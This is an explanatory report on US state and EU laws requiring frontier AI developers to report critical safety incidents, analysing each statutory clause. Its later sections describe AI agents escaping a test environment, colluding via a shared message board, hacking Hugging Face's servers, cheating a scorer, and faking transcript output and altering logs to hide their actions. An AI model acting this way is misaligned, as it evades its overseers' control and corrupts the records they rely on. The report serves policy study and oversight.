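# Mandatory reporting of critical safety incidents in frontier AI: what must be reported, how fast, and how to tell a malfunction from a warning of catastrophe

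## Background: the duty to report and who owes it

Under mandatory incident reporting for frontier AI, companies that build the most capable AI models must by law tell a public authority within hours or days when something goes wrong that bears on catastrophic harm. California has had such a duty since January 2026, New York and Illinois will have one from January 2027, and the European Union has its own version. The US federal government has published voluntary guidance and has also told companies that disclosure is an obligation, without naming a penalty.

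The case for mandatory reporting starts with the fact that developers are the first, and often the only, people to see their models' failures. In 2026, during testing by Anthropic, the US company behind the Claude models, an AI model submitted twenty visa applications through the State Department's public website, one in May and nineteen in August. The department learned of this from Anthropic in October, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). It had processed none of the applications, and no agency systems were compromised, but Anthropic was best placed to connect the applications with an AI model because it was running the test.

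Anthropic came forward, but another company might have reasons not to. A candid report sets out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew at the time. Hoefer (2026) points out in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that a plaintiff or prosecutor would want this information. Most of the people a serious failure would harm are outsiders who cannot see into the company. There is some evidence that failures do stay hidden. In the summer of 2026, models under test at OpenAI compromised another AI company's systems. Developers then quickly found similar incidents at other firms that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed, as Matias and Zhang (2026) recount in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*. A duty to report directly addresses undisclosed incidents, but it does much less about undiscovered ones unless companies must also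 look for them.

### The vocabulary

Most of the legal terms come from California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which New York and Illinois largely copied. The full text is in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, under the title *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

The statute starts from the definition of a foundation model, which is an AI model trained on broad data, general in what it can produce, and adaptable to many tasks. The models behind familiar chatbots are examples. A **frontier model** is a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 basic arithmetic operations. A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained such a model or begun to. Training produces a very large set of numbers, called **model weights**, which help determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone who steals a copy of the weights can use the model without the developer's monitoring.

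An **AI agent** does more than answer questions. In NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), the US standards institute and two federal security agencies define agents as systems that can take in information, interact with an environment and carry out actions on their own in service of a specified goal. Typically that means a model plus software that gives it tools, such as a web browser. (The agencies write "super intelligence" where most people would write "AI". The phrase is the Trump administration's preferred term.)

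Developers try out agents in a **test environment**, a set-up meant to be separate from the real world, often with practice copies of the websites and systems an agent would encounter in real use. The separation can fail. Hoefer relates that in the visa case, the model's task was to fill out a practice copy of the form, but the copy failed to load and the model found the real one.

**Catastrophic risk** has a precise meaning in SB 53, and a demanding one. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind:

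- the model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- the model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as property damage.

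**Loss of control** is harder to define. Roughly, it means that a model acts outside the limits its operators set and they cannot direct or stop it. California's legislature made loss of control a reportable event but did not define it, so lawyers could dispute whether it covers a model that exceeds its limits for a few hours and then stops when told to.

An **incident** is something that has happened, whereas a risk is a possibility. The state laws use the term "critical safety incident", EU law uses "serious incident" and the federal guidance uses "control incident", and these terms do not cover exactly the same events. A **near miss** is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident but did not become one. A **malfunction** is any departure from intended behaviour, from a miscounted column in a spreadsheet to an attack on a stranger's server, so calling an event a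 malfunction does not determine whether the company must report it. California's legislators named both malfunctions and malicious use as sources of catastrophic risk.

### What a reporting duty consists of, and what it is for

A reporting duty has five parts: a trigger (the legal test that makes an event reportable), a deadline (from 24 hours to 15 days in the state laws), a recipient, required content and a penalty for failing to report.

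The required reports can contain very little information. California's form has to cover the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident was associated with internal use of the model. New York's will cover the same four things, according to IRMI, a publisher of risk-management reference material. The penalties are modest for companies of this size. They are at most $1 million per violation in California, and in New York $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

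The trigger is the difficult part, because people want incident reports for different purposes and each purpose favours a different trigger.

One purpose of mandatory reporting is emergency response. The legislature wrote in SB 53's findings that timely reports let the government "monitor, assess, and respond effectively" when a model's new capabilities may threaten the public. An emergency office needs to hear about a small number of grave events while they are still unfolding. It can accept a rough first account, but too many trivial reports could cause it to miss a serious one.

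Learning calls for nearly the opposite. People trying to learn from incidents want reports of near misses as well as injuries, with enough technical detail to explain them, and will accept somewhat slower reporting and less punishment in exchange for candour. Hoefer argues that near misses can show what repeatedly comes close to failing, while an accident reveals what failed once. Aviation has such a system, in which NASA collects confidential safety reports for the aviation regulator.

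Reporting can also provide evidence for later rules. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Scott Singer and others, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes a dilemma for policymakers, who may entrench rules that do not work if they act early and may leave the public exposed if they wait. On this account, SB 53 is partly a way to produce the evidence that future laws will need. For this purpose, it hardly matters whether a report arrives in three days or fifteen, but the categories must stay stable and everyone covered must file completely. Otherwise, a rising count may mean only that companies have become more diligent about paperwork.

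No single trigger does all of this well. California's is narrow, and three of its four kinds of reportable event require that harm has already occurred. This keeps the number of reports small but excludes most near misses, and an emergency office that learns of an incident only after someone is hurt loses part of the benefit of reporting.

### The California Report's case for reporting

California's law, SB 53, grew out of a report by outside experts. In September 2024, the same month he vetoed an earlier AI safety bill, Governor Gavin Newsom asked three scholars from Stanford, Berkeley and the Carnegie Endowment to advise the state on governing generative AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) followed on 17 June 2025, and the law's findings cite it.

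Bommasani and colleagues assume that even perfectly designed safety policies cannot prevent every serious failure, so a government needs a way to learn about the failures that still occur. They propose adverse event reporting, a term used in medicine, and expect four benefits. Regulators would learn of harms that nobody had anticipated. Companies would fix problems before they became expensive, and pooled reports could expose a weakness that several systems share. Government and industry would work from the same facts. The system would also be fairly cheap, because a company bears reporting costs only when an event occurs and the agency mostly waits for reports.

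They acknowledge several obstacles. Somebody has to define which events are reportable, and somebody has to read the reports. Running the federal scheme for mandatory cyber-incident reports is estimated to cost billions of dollars over ten years, though they think the benefits likely far exceed the cost. Compliance can also be poor even where the law requires reporting, as some evidence on vaccine reactions suggests. They advise starting with a tightly defined set of harms, because overly broad schemes in other fields have made important reports hard to find among unimportant ones, and widening or revising the criteria as reports come in. They recommend that reporting be mandatory for developers and voluntary for users.

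The argument is good, but it has two weaknesses. The first benefit, learning of harms nobody foresaw, is hard to achieve with a short list of harms drawn up beforehand, so the plan works only if someone revises the list. The plan is also cheap because it relies on companies to submit reports, but this allows a company with reasons to keep quiet to do so.

The report also dates from a time when the obvious worry was what models would do after release, and its chapter on adverse events is about "post-deployment" monitoring. The visa applications, however, came out of testing. The legislators went further than their advisers by making SB 53's duty cover any critical safety incident involving a developer's frontier models, released or not.

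### From the report to the laws

Newsom's signature made SB 53 law on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* compares the two versions. The original law barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which started at 100 dead or seriously injured people. The amendment removed that bar and a yearly outside audit, and replaced the definition of critical harm with California's definition of catastrophic risk. New York kept its reporting deadline, which is much shorter than California's, but assigned oversight to its financial regulator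 instead of its homeland security division.

Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which also resembles California's law but brings back the outside audit. The duty to report incidents is among the first provisions to take effect, on 1 January 2027 according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The requirements for safety frameworks and audits take effect a year later.

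| State | Signed | Duty to report in force | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53) | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York (RAISE Act) | 19 December 2025, amended 27 March 2026 | 1 January 2027 | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois (SB 315) | 6 July 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Emergency Management Agency and the attorney general |

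As of early December 2026, California's is the only one of the three state reporting duties in force. The European Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2026.

The federal government acted last, and its actions were inconsistent. In December 2025 the White House ordered the Federal Communications Commission to begin considering a federal reporting standard that would purport to override state laws. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) notes that the commission had yet to act by July 2026. After Anthropic's disclosures in October 2026, the White House's AI task force declared that companies must disclose incidents immediately and remedy the harm, and called this a national security obligation. Aydogan reports that the task force's statement specified no enforcement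 mechanism or penalty. Days later NIST, NSA and CISA published their ten key practices, all voluntary, which include notifying the government.

### Who has to report

All three states set the outer threshold at 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a model can cross the threshold after its initial training ends. In California, the duty applies to anyone who has "initiated the training" of such a model, so a company can owe reports before it has a product. According to Crowell & Moring, only a handful of models were above the threshold in July 2026. The firm cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25, so its rules cover more models.

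The states classify a frontier developer as "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Large developers have heavier obligations, such as publishing a safety framework, but the duty to report incidents applies to every frontier developer in California, New York and Illinois, whatever its revenue. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* confirms this for California.

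In California and New York, the civil penalty for failing to report applies only to large developers. A well-funded start-up could train a model past the threshold years before it earns $500 million. It would have to report incidents to California, but the act provides no fine if it doesn't.

Crowell & Moring read all three state laws as reaching any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, which would cover effectively every major developer in the world. New York's act applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, wholly or in part. California's act contains no express territorial limit, although Cooley notes that the state's courts generally presume that its laws do not apply outside California. New York exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state for academic research.

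These laws do not require anyone to report incidents involving models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. SB 53 encourages frontier developers to report critical safety incidents involving foundation models below this threshold, and it lets members of the public file reports, but both are voluntary. Matias and Zhang think this leaves out too much. They cite June 2026 work by University of Toronto researchers, who showed that publicly available models small enough to run locally could power a computer worm that adapts its strategy as it spreads between devices. California's legislators wrote into SB 53 that models behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation. They also required the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to change the definitions of frontier model and frontier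 developer.

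## What California, New York and Illinois make reportable

Whether a developer has to report an event to California depends on a definition of about a hundred words. In AGORA's copy of the statute, a critical safety incident is any one of four things:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or modification or theft of them, that leads to death or bodily injury (the weights clause);
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised (the catastrophic-harm clause);
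- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury (the loss-of-control clause);
- a frontier model's deception of its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, if the manner of it shows materially increased catastrophic risk (the deception clause).

Of California's four clauses, only the one on deception covers an event that has harmed nobody. New York and Illinois copied all four, so nearly everything that is true of California's wording is true of theirs too.

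### Stolen weights and loss of control

The weights clause covers theft by hackers, spies and dishonest employees, but the theft is reportable only if it leads to injury. Any injury would come when someone uses the stolen model to do harm. That could be a year later and in another country, and the developer might never learn that its model was involved. The statute also doesn't specify how closely the injury must be connected to the theft.

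A minor injury to one person is enough, because "bodily injury" has no qualifier here, whereas the definition of catastrophic risk uses "serious injury". A broken wrist would count. Financial loss of any size would not, because this clause doesn't cover property damage. The same is true of loss of control. A model's escape from its developer's control is reportable if it causes even a sprained ankle, but probably not if the only harm is the destruction of $900 million of data.

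The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis for a hearing on 16 July 2025, comes closest in the legislative record to defining "loss of control". It describes models acting harmfully while no human overseer is directly in control of them. That description is broad, since people routinely leave AI agents to work unattended, and it never became part of the bill. The legislature's definition of catastrophic risk instead uses the phrase "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", which suggests a model acting to escape control. Loss of control may be broader than evasion, since a developer also loses control of a model when an outsider hijacks it.

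### Harm from a catastrophic risk

The catastrophic-harm clause covers "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk." Its meaning depends almost entirely on the definition of catastrophic risk, which sets a threshold of more than 50 people dead or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in property damage. The definition also has several other conditions, each of which excludes some disasters.

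The risk has to be foreseeable, so on a literal reading, harm that nobody could have foreseen does not qualify, however many people it kills. After a disaster, a court would probably interpret "foreseeable" broadly. Still, the condition is odd in a law whose advisers hoped that reporting would uncover unanticipated harms.

The harm must also come from a single incident. If a model stole $10 million from each of 150 companies over a year, the total would be $1.5 billion, but a developer could argue that these were 150 incidents and that none came near the threshold.

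The model must also have done one of the listed things: helped with a weapon of mass destruction, evaded control or, while unsupervised, carried out a cyberattack or one of four crimes, including murder and assault. This excludes many ordinary malfunctions. Suppose hospitals use a frontier model to calculate drug doses, and an arithmetic error kills sixty patients. The model did not help with a weapon or carry out a cyberattack. A pharmacist who made the same mistake would not normally be guilty of murder or assault. The model was doing the job it was given, so it is hard to say that it evaded control. Its developer could reasonably argue that it does not have to report the incident to California.

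Malicious use can also fall outside the reporting requirements. A cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", and the legislature did not specify whose oversight matters. If a ransomware gang directs a model step by step through an attack on a hospital network, the attack may not count, because the criminals are supervising the model. For weapons, by contrast, the statute covers a model that assists a human.

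Three exclusions narrow the definition further:

- The risk cannot come from information the model outputs if a substantially similar version is publicly accessible from a source other than a foundation model.
- Lawful activity of the federal government does not count.
- Harm from a model combined with other software does not count if the model made no material contribution to it.

Of these, the exclusion for public information is the hardest to apply. A model that recites a published laboratory protocol adds little to what is already available, but one that gathers facts from forty papers, corrects the errors and explains the steps in order adds a lot, even though every fact was public. The words "substantially similar form" support treating the second model's output as outside the exclusion. So does the Assembly committee's July analysis, which contrasts a search engine that points to information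 about pathogens with a model that synthesises it into guidance for making one.

"Property" includes intangible property, so stolen cryptocurrency would presumably count towards the $1 billion.

### Does harm below the threshold count?

Suppose a model gives a man expert-level help in making a nerve agent, and he kills twelve people with it. Nobody stole the model's weights or lost control of it, and it did not deceive its developer. So the developer has to report the deaths only if they count as harm from a catastrophic risk that materialised, and the statute can be read either way on whether they do.

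On the stricter reading, the twelve deaths are not reportable. A risk materialises when the feared harm happens, and here that harm is more than 50 casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. The rest of the definition fits this reading, since legislators wrote "death or bodily injury" where they wanted a single injury to be enough. The July analysis also describes the threshold as one under which "only the most dire situations are captured".

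On the wider reading the deaths do count, because the legislature attached the number to the risk and not to the "harm". The risk concerns what could have happened, and a nerve agent made with expert help could foreseeably have killed hundreds. On this view the risk materialised when the man released the agent, and any injury that followed is the harm. The legislature's stated aim that authorities learn promptly of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety" supports this reading, since they learn little about an emerging risk if the developer can wait until there are more than 50 victims. The stricter reading also makes the duty to report depend on luck, such as the wind direction.

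Legislators removed property damage from the loss-of-control clause during drafting. The wider reading, under which any harm is enough for the catastrophic-harm clause, would partly undo that change by making property damage reportable whenever the escape could have become a catastrophe.

The stricter reading is probably better, because it gives "materialization" its ordinary meaning. But the argument is close, and a careful developer would report the twelve deaths anyway. Neither committee analysis discusses the question. Both give the example of a developer detecting that its model has helped someone develop a bioweapon, as an incident urgent enough for immediate notice to law enforcement. If nobody has released the weapon, there may be no harm yet, and the event then fits neither reading. The committee's staff seem to have thought the definition was wider than it is.

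### Deception of the developer

The deception clause is the only one that can give the state a warning before anyone is hurt. All of these conditions have to hold at once:

1. The model uses deceptive techniques.
2. It uses them against its developer.
3. The deception serves to subvert the developer's own controls or monitoring.
4. It happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.
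5. The manner of it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

The term "deceptive techniques" is not defined. Falsifying a log to hide a forbidden action would surely qualify. Switching off a monitoring program in plain view would not, although it leaves the developer equally unable to see what the model is doing. A mistake in a status report presumably isn't deception either, but engineers may find it difficult to tell whether a model's false statement was a mistake or an attempt to deceive.

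This clause covers only deception of the developer. It does not cover a model that deceives a customer, a supplier or a stranger, or one that tricks its way past a customer's security while working on the customer's systems. As an example of evading human oversight, the July analysis describes how OpenAI's GPT-4, during testing, told a hired worker that it was a vision-impaired human so that the worker would help it past a check for bots. That would not be reportable under this clause, because the model deceived the worker and not OpenAI.

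An attempt to subvert the controls is probably enough, because the legislature described a model that uses deception "to subvert" them and did not require that it succeed. A developer that catches the model in time may therefore still have to report.

The exception for evaluations is sensible and fairly narrow. Researchers deliberately design tests to elicit deception from models, and if companies had to report every test that succeeded, they would have a reason to test less. But the exception covers only tests designed for this purpose. It does not apply if engineers are measuring how well a model writes code and the model fakes its results to get past a monitor.

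The final condition is the most demanding. The developer must conclude that the episode demonstrates, rather than merely suggests, a materially higher chance of an event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. The legislature set no baseline for measuring the increase. A company that already believed its model was prone to deception could argue that another instance taught it nothing new, and so have less to report than a company that trusted its model more. Two honest companies could reach opposite conclusions from the same log. The statute's only early-warning trigger therefore depends on the judgement of the company that would have to file the report.

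### Events that fall outside

The following cases are invented. An emergency office might want to know about each of them, but none would be reportable as described, at least on the stricter reading of the catastrophic-harm clause.

| Event | Why it falls outside | What would make it reportable |
|---|---|---|
| Spies copy the weights of a company's best model. Nobody is hurt. | The weights clause requires death or bodily injury. | Someone uses the copy and a person is injured as a result. |
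| A model leaves its test environment, breaks into a freight company's servers and copies customer files. Repairs cost $3 million. | Nobody is injured and the damage is far below $1 billion. | The intrusion disables a lorry's brakes and the driver is injured. |
| A model poses as an employee and talks a supplier's help desk into giving it a password. | The model deceived the supplier, not its developer. | The model also conceals this from its developer's monitoring, in a manner that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. |
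| A model helps a user design a pathogen. Police arrest the user before anything leaves the laboratory. | There is no harm, and the model did not deceive its developer. | The user releases the pathogen and more than 50 people die. |

The theft of weights is the most worrying of these. The thief can try to train the model's safeguards away, and the developer cannot take the copy back. A warning would be most useful in the days after a theft. Large developers must publish how they protect unreleased weights, and must regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. Neither duty expressly requires them to report a theft to the state.

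The duty covers incidents "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models". If a developer publishes a model's weights and someone else retrains it, it is unclear whether the result is still the developer's model. Business groups asked legislators to settle this in July and September 2025, but the enacted definition does not.

### How the injury requirements got into the bill

The July analysis reproduces the 8 July 2025 version of SB 53, which did not yet require injury and counted any unauthorised access to model weights as a critical safety incident. The same committee's second *SB 53* analysis (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025), for a hearing on 11 September, covers the 5 September text, whose incident definition matches the one the governor signed.

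| Event | 8 July text | 5 September text |
|---|---|---|
| Access to, modification of or theft of weights | Reportable with or without harm | Only if death or bodily injury results |
| Loss of control | If it causes "death, bodily injury, or damage to rights in money or property" | If it causes death or bodily injury |
| Deception of the developer | Reportable unless a test was designed to elicit it | Must also show materially increased catastrophic risk |
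| Harm from a catastrophic risk | Threshold of more than 100 people or $1 billion | Threshold of more than 50 people or $1 billion |

In July the committee's amendments had gone the other way, lowering the casualty threshold from 100 to 50 and adding a fifth kind of incident. Developers would have had to report when a model first reached one of the danger thresholds in their own safety protocols. Such a report would have been purely an early warning, since the model would not have had to misbehave. The committee had been impressed by documents in which Google and OpenAI wrote that their models were close to such thresholds in cyberattacks and biology. The proposal's obvious weakness was that a company could set its thresholds so high that its models never reached them. By September the definition no longer included this fifth kind of incident.

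Legislators also narrowed the definition of catastrophic risk. The July version included harm from a "scheme, or course of conduct" as well as from a single incident, which would have covered the model that robbed 150 companies. It also included a model that could "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", which would have covered the ransomware gang. Legislators dropped both phrases after a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce objected that the first vastly expanded the bill and that widely available software can already assist in a cyberattack.

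The official explanation for the injury requirements, given in the September analysis, is that legislators narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", partly by limiting certain categories of incident "to those that actually result in harm". Neither analysis contains an argument for or against that specific change, so the reasons have to be inferred from what each side wrote about the bill more generally.

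The opponents' letters from July contain the best clues. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, objected to including abstract risks such as evasion of human control, and feared that companies would face investigation over "what a model might enable rather than what it has demonstrably done". The Chamber of Commerce's coalition asked legislators to "eliminate vague triggers". An injury requirement addresses both complaints, because an injury is much easier to establish than an increase in risk.

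The July text was also too broad in places. An engineer opening a file of weights after their permission had lapsed would have counted as a critical safety incident. So would an agent exceeding its limits and wasting twenty dollars of someone's money, because the text set no minimum for property damage. An emergency office could have received many such reports.

But legislators had other ways to keep trivial reports out. They could have limited the weights clause to theft by outsiders, or set a minimum amount of property damage. They could also have required a materially increased catastrophic risk for stolen weights and loss of control, as they did for deception. That requirement would have kept the theft of a dangerous model reportable and excluded the case of the engineer whose permission had lapsed.

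The Secure AI Project, which co-sponsored the bill, and its allies had praised the July version for having a "tightly defined set of critical safety incidents". Nobody addresses the injury requirement in the letters that the September analysis reproduces. Anthropic endorsed the bill and listed incident reporting among its benefits without commenting on the definition. The business groups welcomed the recent amendments in general terms, then discussed penalties and the time allowed for investigation.

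The committee's staff did not fully update their commentary to match the new text. Both analyses describe a system in which potential harms "are identified and mitigated before escalating into catastrophes". That was a fair description in July, when a stolen model was reportable on the day of the theft. By September it fitted only the deception clause and, on a generous reading, injuries too small to be catastrophes themselves. Both analyses also state that the California and New York bills define critical incidents similarly, which was no longer true by September.

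### New York's original definition

The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 used the term "safety incident". As the National Law Review summarised it, this meant a known case of critical harm, or one of four kinds of event that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm":

- a frontier model autonomously doing something other than what a user requested;
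- theft, malicious use, accidental release or escape of model weights, or unauthorised access to them;
- critical failure of technical or administrative controls;
- unauthorised use of a frontier model.

None of the four required an injury. The stolen weights in the table would almost certainly have been reportable, because the theft of a capable model is good evidence of increased risk. The break-in at the freight company and the deception of the supplier's help desk might well have been reportable too, as autonomous behaviour that no user requested. A failed control would have counted even if the model had behaved properly.

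This definition was better suited to early warning, but it would have been hard to apply. Agents constantly take small steps that nobody asked for, so the first kind of event would have covered a great deal of harmless activity. To know what to report, the developer would have had to decide many times a day whether a step was evidence of increased risk. California's deception clause requires a similar judgement, but about far fewer events.

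Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that Governor Hochul opened negotiations with a proposal nearly identical to California's SB 53, and that legislators then won back some measures that went beyond it. They did not win back the wider definition of an incident. The amending law, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, replaced the original article with one containing California's four clauses.

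### Where the three texts differ

New York and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* define critical safety incident and catastrophic risk in the same words as California, apart from numbering, punctuation and the way figures are written. The three states differ in the provisions surrounding these definitions.

| Provision | California | New York | Illinois |
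|---|---|---|---|
| Who is a frontier developer | A person who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model | Same as California | A person who "trains, or initiates the training of" one |
| Sharing a model with outsiders is not deployment if the main purpose is | "developing or evaluating" it | Same as California | "researching, developing, or evaluating" it |
| Encourages voluntary reports about models below the frontier threshold | Yes | No | Yes |
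| What reporting enables government to do, in the legislature's findings | "monitor, assess, and respond effectively" | "monitor effectively" | The act opens with definitions, not findings |

Most of these differences in wording have little practical effect. Illinois's extra word "researching" hardly changes which incidents are reportable, because catastrophic risk can arise from developing, storing or using a model as well as from deploying it. Illinois's present tense probably means the same as California's past tense. California and New York make it clearer than Illinois does that the duty can begin during training, because both cover a developer that "intends to use" enough computing power to pass the threshold.

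New York's legislative findings could matter more. They omit California's statements that reports help the government respond and that malfunctions and loss of control are among the sources of catastrophic risk. Someone arguing for the wider reading of the catastrophic-harm clause would rely on the law's purpose, and New York's findings state less of it. A California court's ruling would not bind judges in New York or Illinois, so courts in the three states could interpret the same words differently.

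The states also differ in how easily the definition of "critical safety incident" might change. California's Department of Technology reviews some of the law's definitions each year, but only those that determine which models and companies the law covers. California's Office of Emergency Services will publish yearly summaries of the incidents it has reviewed, but these will include little about events that nobody had to report. In New York and Illinois, the agencies' annual reports must include any recommended updates to the law and anything else the agency considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. Officials could use these reports to point out what the definition misses, though New York's first is not due until 2028 and Illinois's until 2029.

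## The incidents of 2026 tested against the state definitions

In July 2026, AI agents got out of their test environment and broke into another company's servers, much as in the freight-company example. California's Office of Emergency Services has said publicly that the developer did not have to report it. The office addressed only that event. Two other events of 2026 involved a batch of visa applications and the weakening of safety monitoring at OpenAI, and how the statute applies to them is a matter of interpretation. The answers should be the same in New York and Illinois, which copied the definition.

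### The breach of Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a widely used platform for sharing AI models and datasets. On 16 July it disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the break-in came from its own models, which it had been testing.

The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can hack. An agent has to exploit a weakness in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI wanted to see the models' full ability, so it ran them without the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. According to OpenAI's fuller account from 26 August, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some tasks may have no known solution. Agents stuck on those tasks rarely gave up.

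The test environments shared one internal service, which supplied software packages. Agents found flaws in it and used it to leave each other messages and reach the internet. Some then searched outside services for the test answers. From 10 July they used stray login credentials and previously unknown software flaws to run code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers.

OpenAI gave two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents did and thought. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarised what they found. Between 7 and 13 July about 1,200 agents used the message board, and 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. An unreleased research model carried out most of the attack. Most of the agents already had the correct answer by cheating, but they believed that the automatic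 scorer would reject an answer obtained that way. The hacking was pointless because OpenAI had not set up the scorer to check how answers were obtained.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without OpenAI's help. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, and its staff linked it to Hugging Face the next day. They had earlier chances to notice the problem. In late May, one internal team saw an agent using the message board and also saw some forbidden internet access. On 4 July, heavy agent activity knocked out the package service. Security staff rebuilt the service, which happened to wipe the message board, but the agents had a new board by 8 July.

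No one was injured. The agents took a limited amount of private data, copied some private test data into a public dataset, and obtained credentials, including some for Hugging Face's internal messaging platform. They also got into four accounts on other companies' services. John Lindsay of OpenAI told a California Assembly hearing on 10 August that the company had found no evidence of broad access to Hugging Face's customer data, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026).

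### Why California did not require a report

At the same hearing, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. Pho (2026) reported the remark in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, published by the San Francisco news site Mission Local. A spokesperson for the office later told the site that the legislature had not meant the law to cover every security breach involving an AI company. Neither statement explains which words of the definition the breach failed to satisfy. Snow's remark was also not a formal ruling, and a court could disagree with it.

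Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, a legal commentary from July, immediately set aside three of the four clauses because each requires a kind of actual harm that had not occurred.

The weights clause needs a death or a bodily injury, so it would not apply even if the agents had reached a model's weights.

The loss-of-control clause fits the conduct well, because hundreds of agents acted for days outside the limits OpenAI had set, with no human directing them. But the clause also requires death or bodily injury. If the agents had disrupted a hospital's computers and a patient had been hurt as a result, OpenAI would have had to report the same behaviour to the state.

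This clause is easy to confuse with the definition of catastrophic risk. At the hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said loss of control under SB 53 must foreseeably lead to 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. Those thresholds apply to catastrophic risk, while a single injury is enough for loss of control. The mistake makes no difference to the Hugging Face case, but a company's compliance staff could make it too, since even the chair of the committee that wrote the bill's analyses did.

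The incident comes closer to meeting the catastrophic-harm clause than it first appears to. The statute lists cyberattacks that models carry out with no meaningful human oversight, and this was one. On the stricter reading, it still doesn't qualify, because the damage was nowhere near $1 billion. On the wider reading, any harm counts if the risk behind it was catastrophic, which would require showing a foreseeable and material risk of damage on that scale. The agents gained administrator-level access to several groups of Hugging Face's servers, and an intruder intent on destruction could have done a great deal of damage with it. But these agents were trying to get test answers. A billion-dollar loss was possible, but calling it a material risk would be a stretch.

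### Whether the agents deceived OpenAI

When Arnold and Llerena wrote, the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The investigators' report later showed that they had. As Greenblatt relates, the agents spent days trying to make their cheating look legitimate, and they tried to manipulate the scorer. They also developed a way to make the record show one command while they ran another, and more than 96 of the transcripts (over 7%) contain output faked this way. Some agents altered activity logs after the fact, though the investigators did not see them alter the records behind the transcripts.

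However, the same report found that agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". They were trying to fool the scorer. All the faked outputs the investigators saw were trial runs and easy to notice. A typical example of the most severe attempts to mislead a person was a malicious software change with a misleading description.

The better view is that faking transcripts meets the part of the definition about deceiving the developer to get round its controls or monitoring, even though the attempt was clumsy. An engineer would read a transcript to find out what an agent had done. The attempts to fool the scorer are a less clear case, because a scorer only marks tests, and cheating it arguably spoils a measurement without disabling any control. But a company running thousands of agents watches them mainly through software, so if only lies told to a human counted, the clause would not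 cover most of the ways a model could deceive its developer.

The statute's exception for evaluations is narrower than KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* suggests. The article describes the statute as expressly excluding the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running. The legislature excluded deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", and "this behavior" means deceiving the developer to get round its controls. OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking, in a closed environment, against software it had chosen. Arnold and Llerena also think the exception arguably does not apply. The other three clauses do not contain the exception, so an injury during a test would be reportable whatever the test was for.

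The remaining requirement is that the model act "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", which Arnold and Llerena considered the hardest part to satisfy. They reasoned that an incident with limited financial harm and no injuries falls far short of the mass casualties or enormous losses the statute describes.

OpenAI's own statements in August support the opposite view better than its critics' arguments do. The company called the breach a "warning shot" and wrote that its models had become powerful, persistent and collaborative enough to find and exploit weaknesses across multiple computer systems unless safeguards stopped them. After the incident, OpenAI seems to have concluded that the danger is greater than it had thought.

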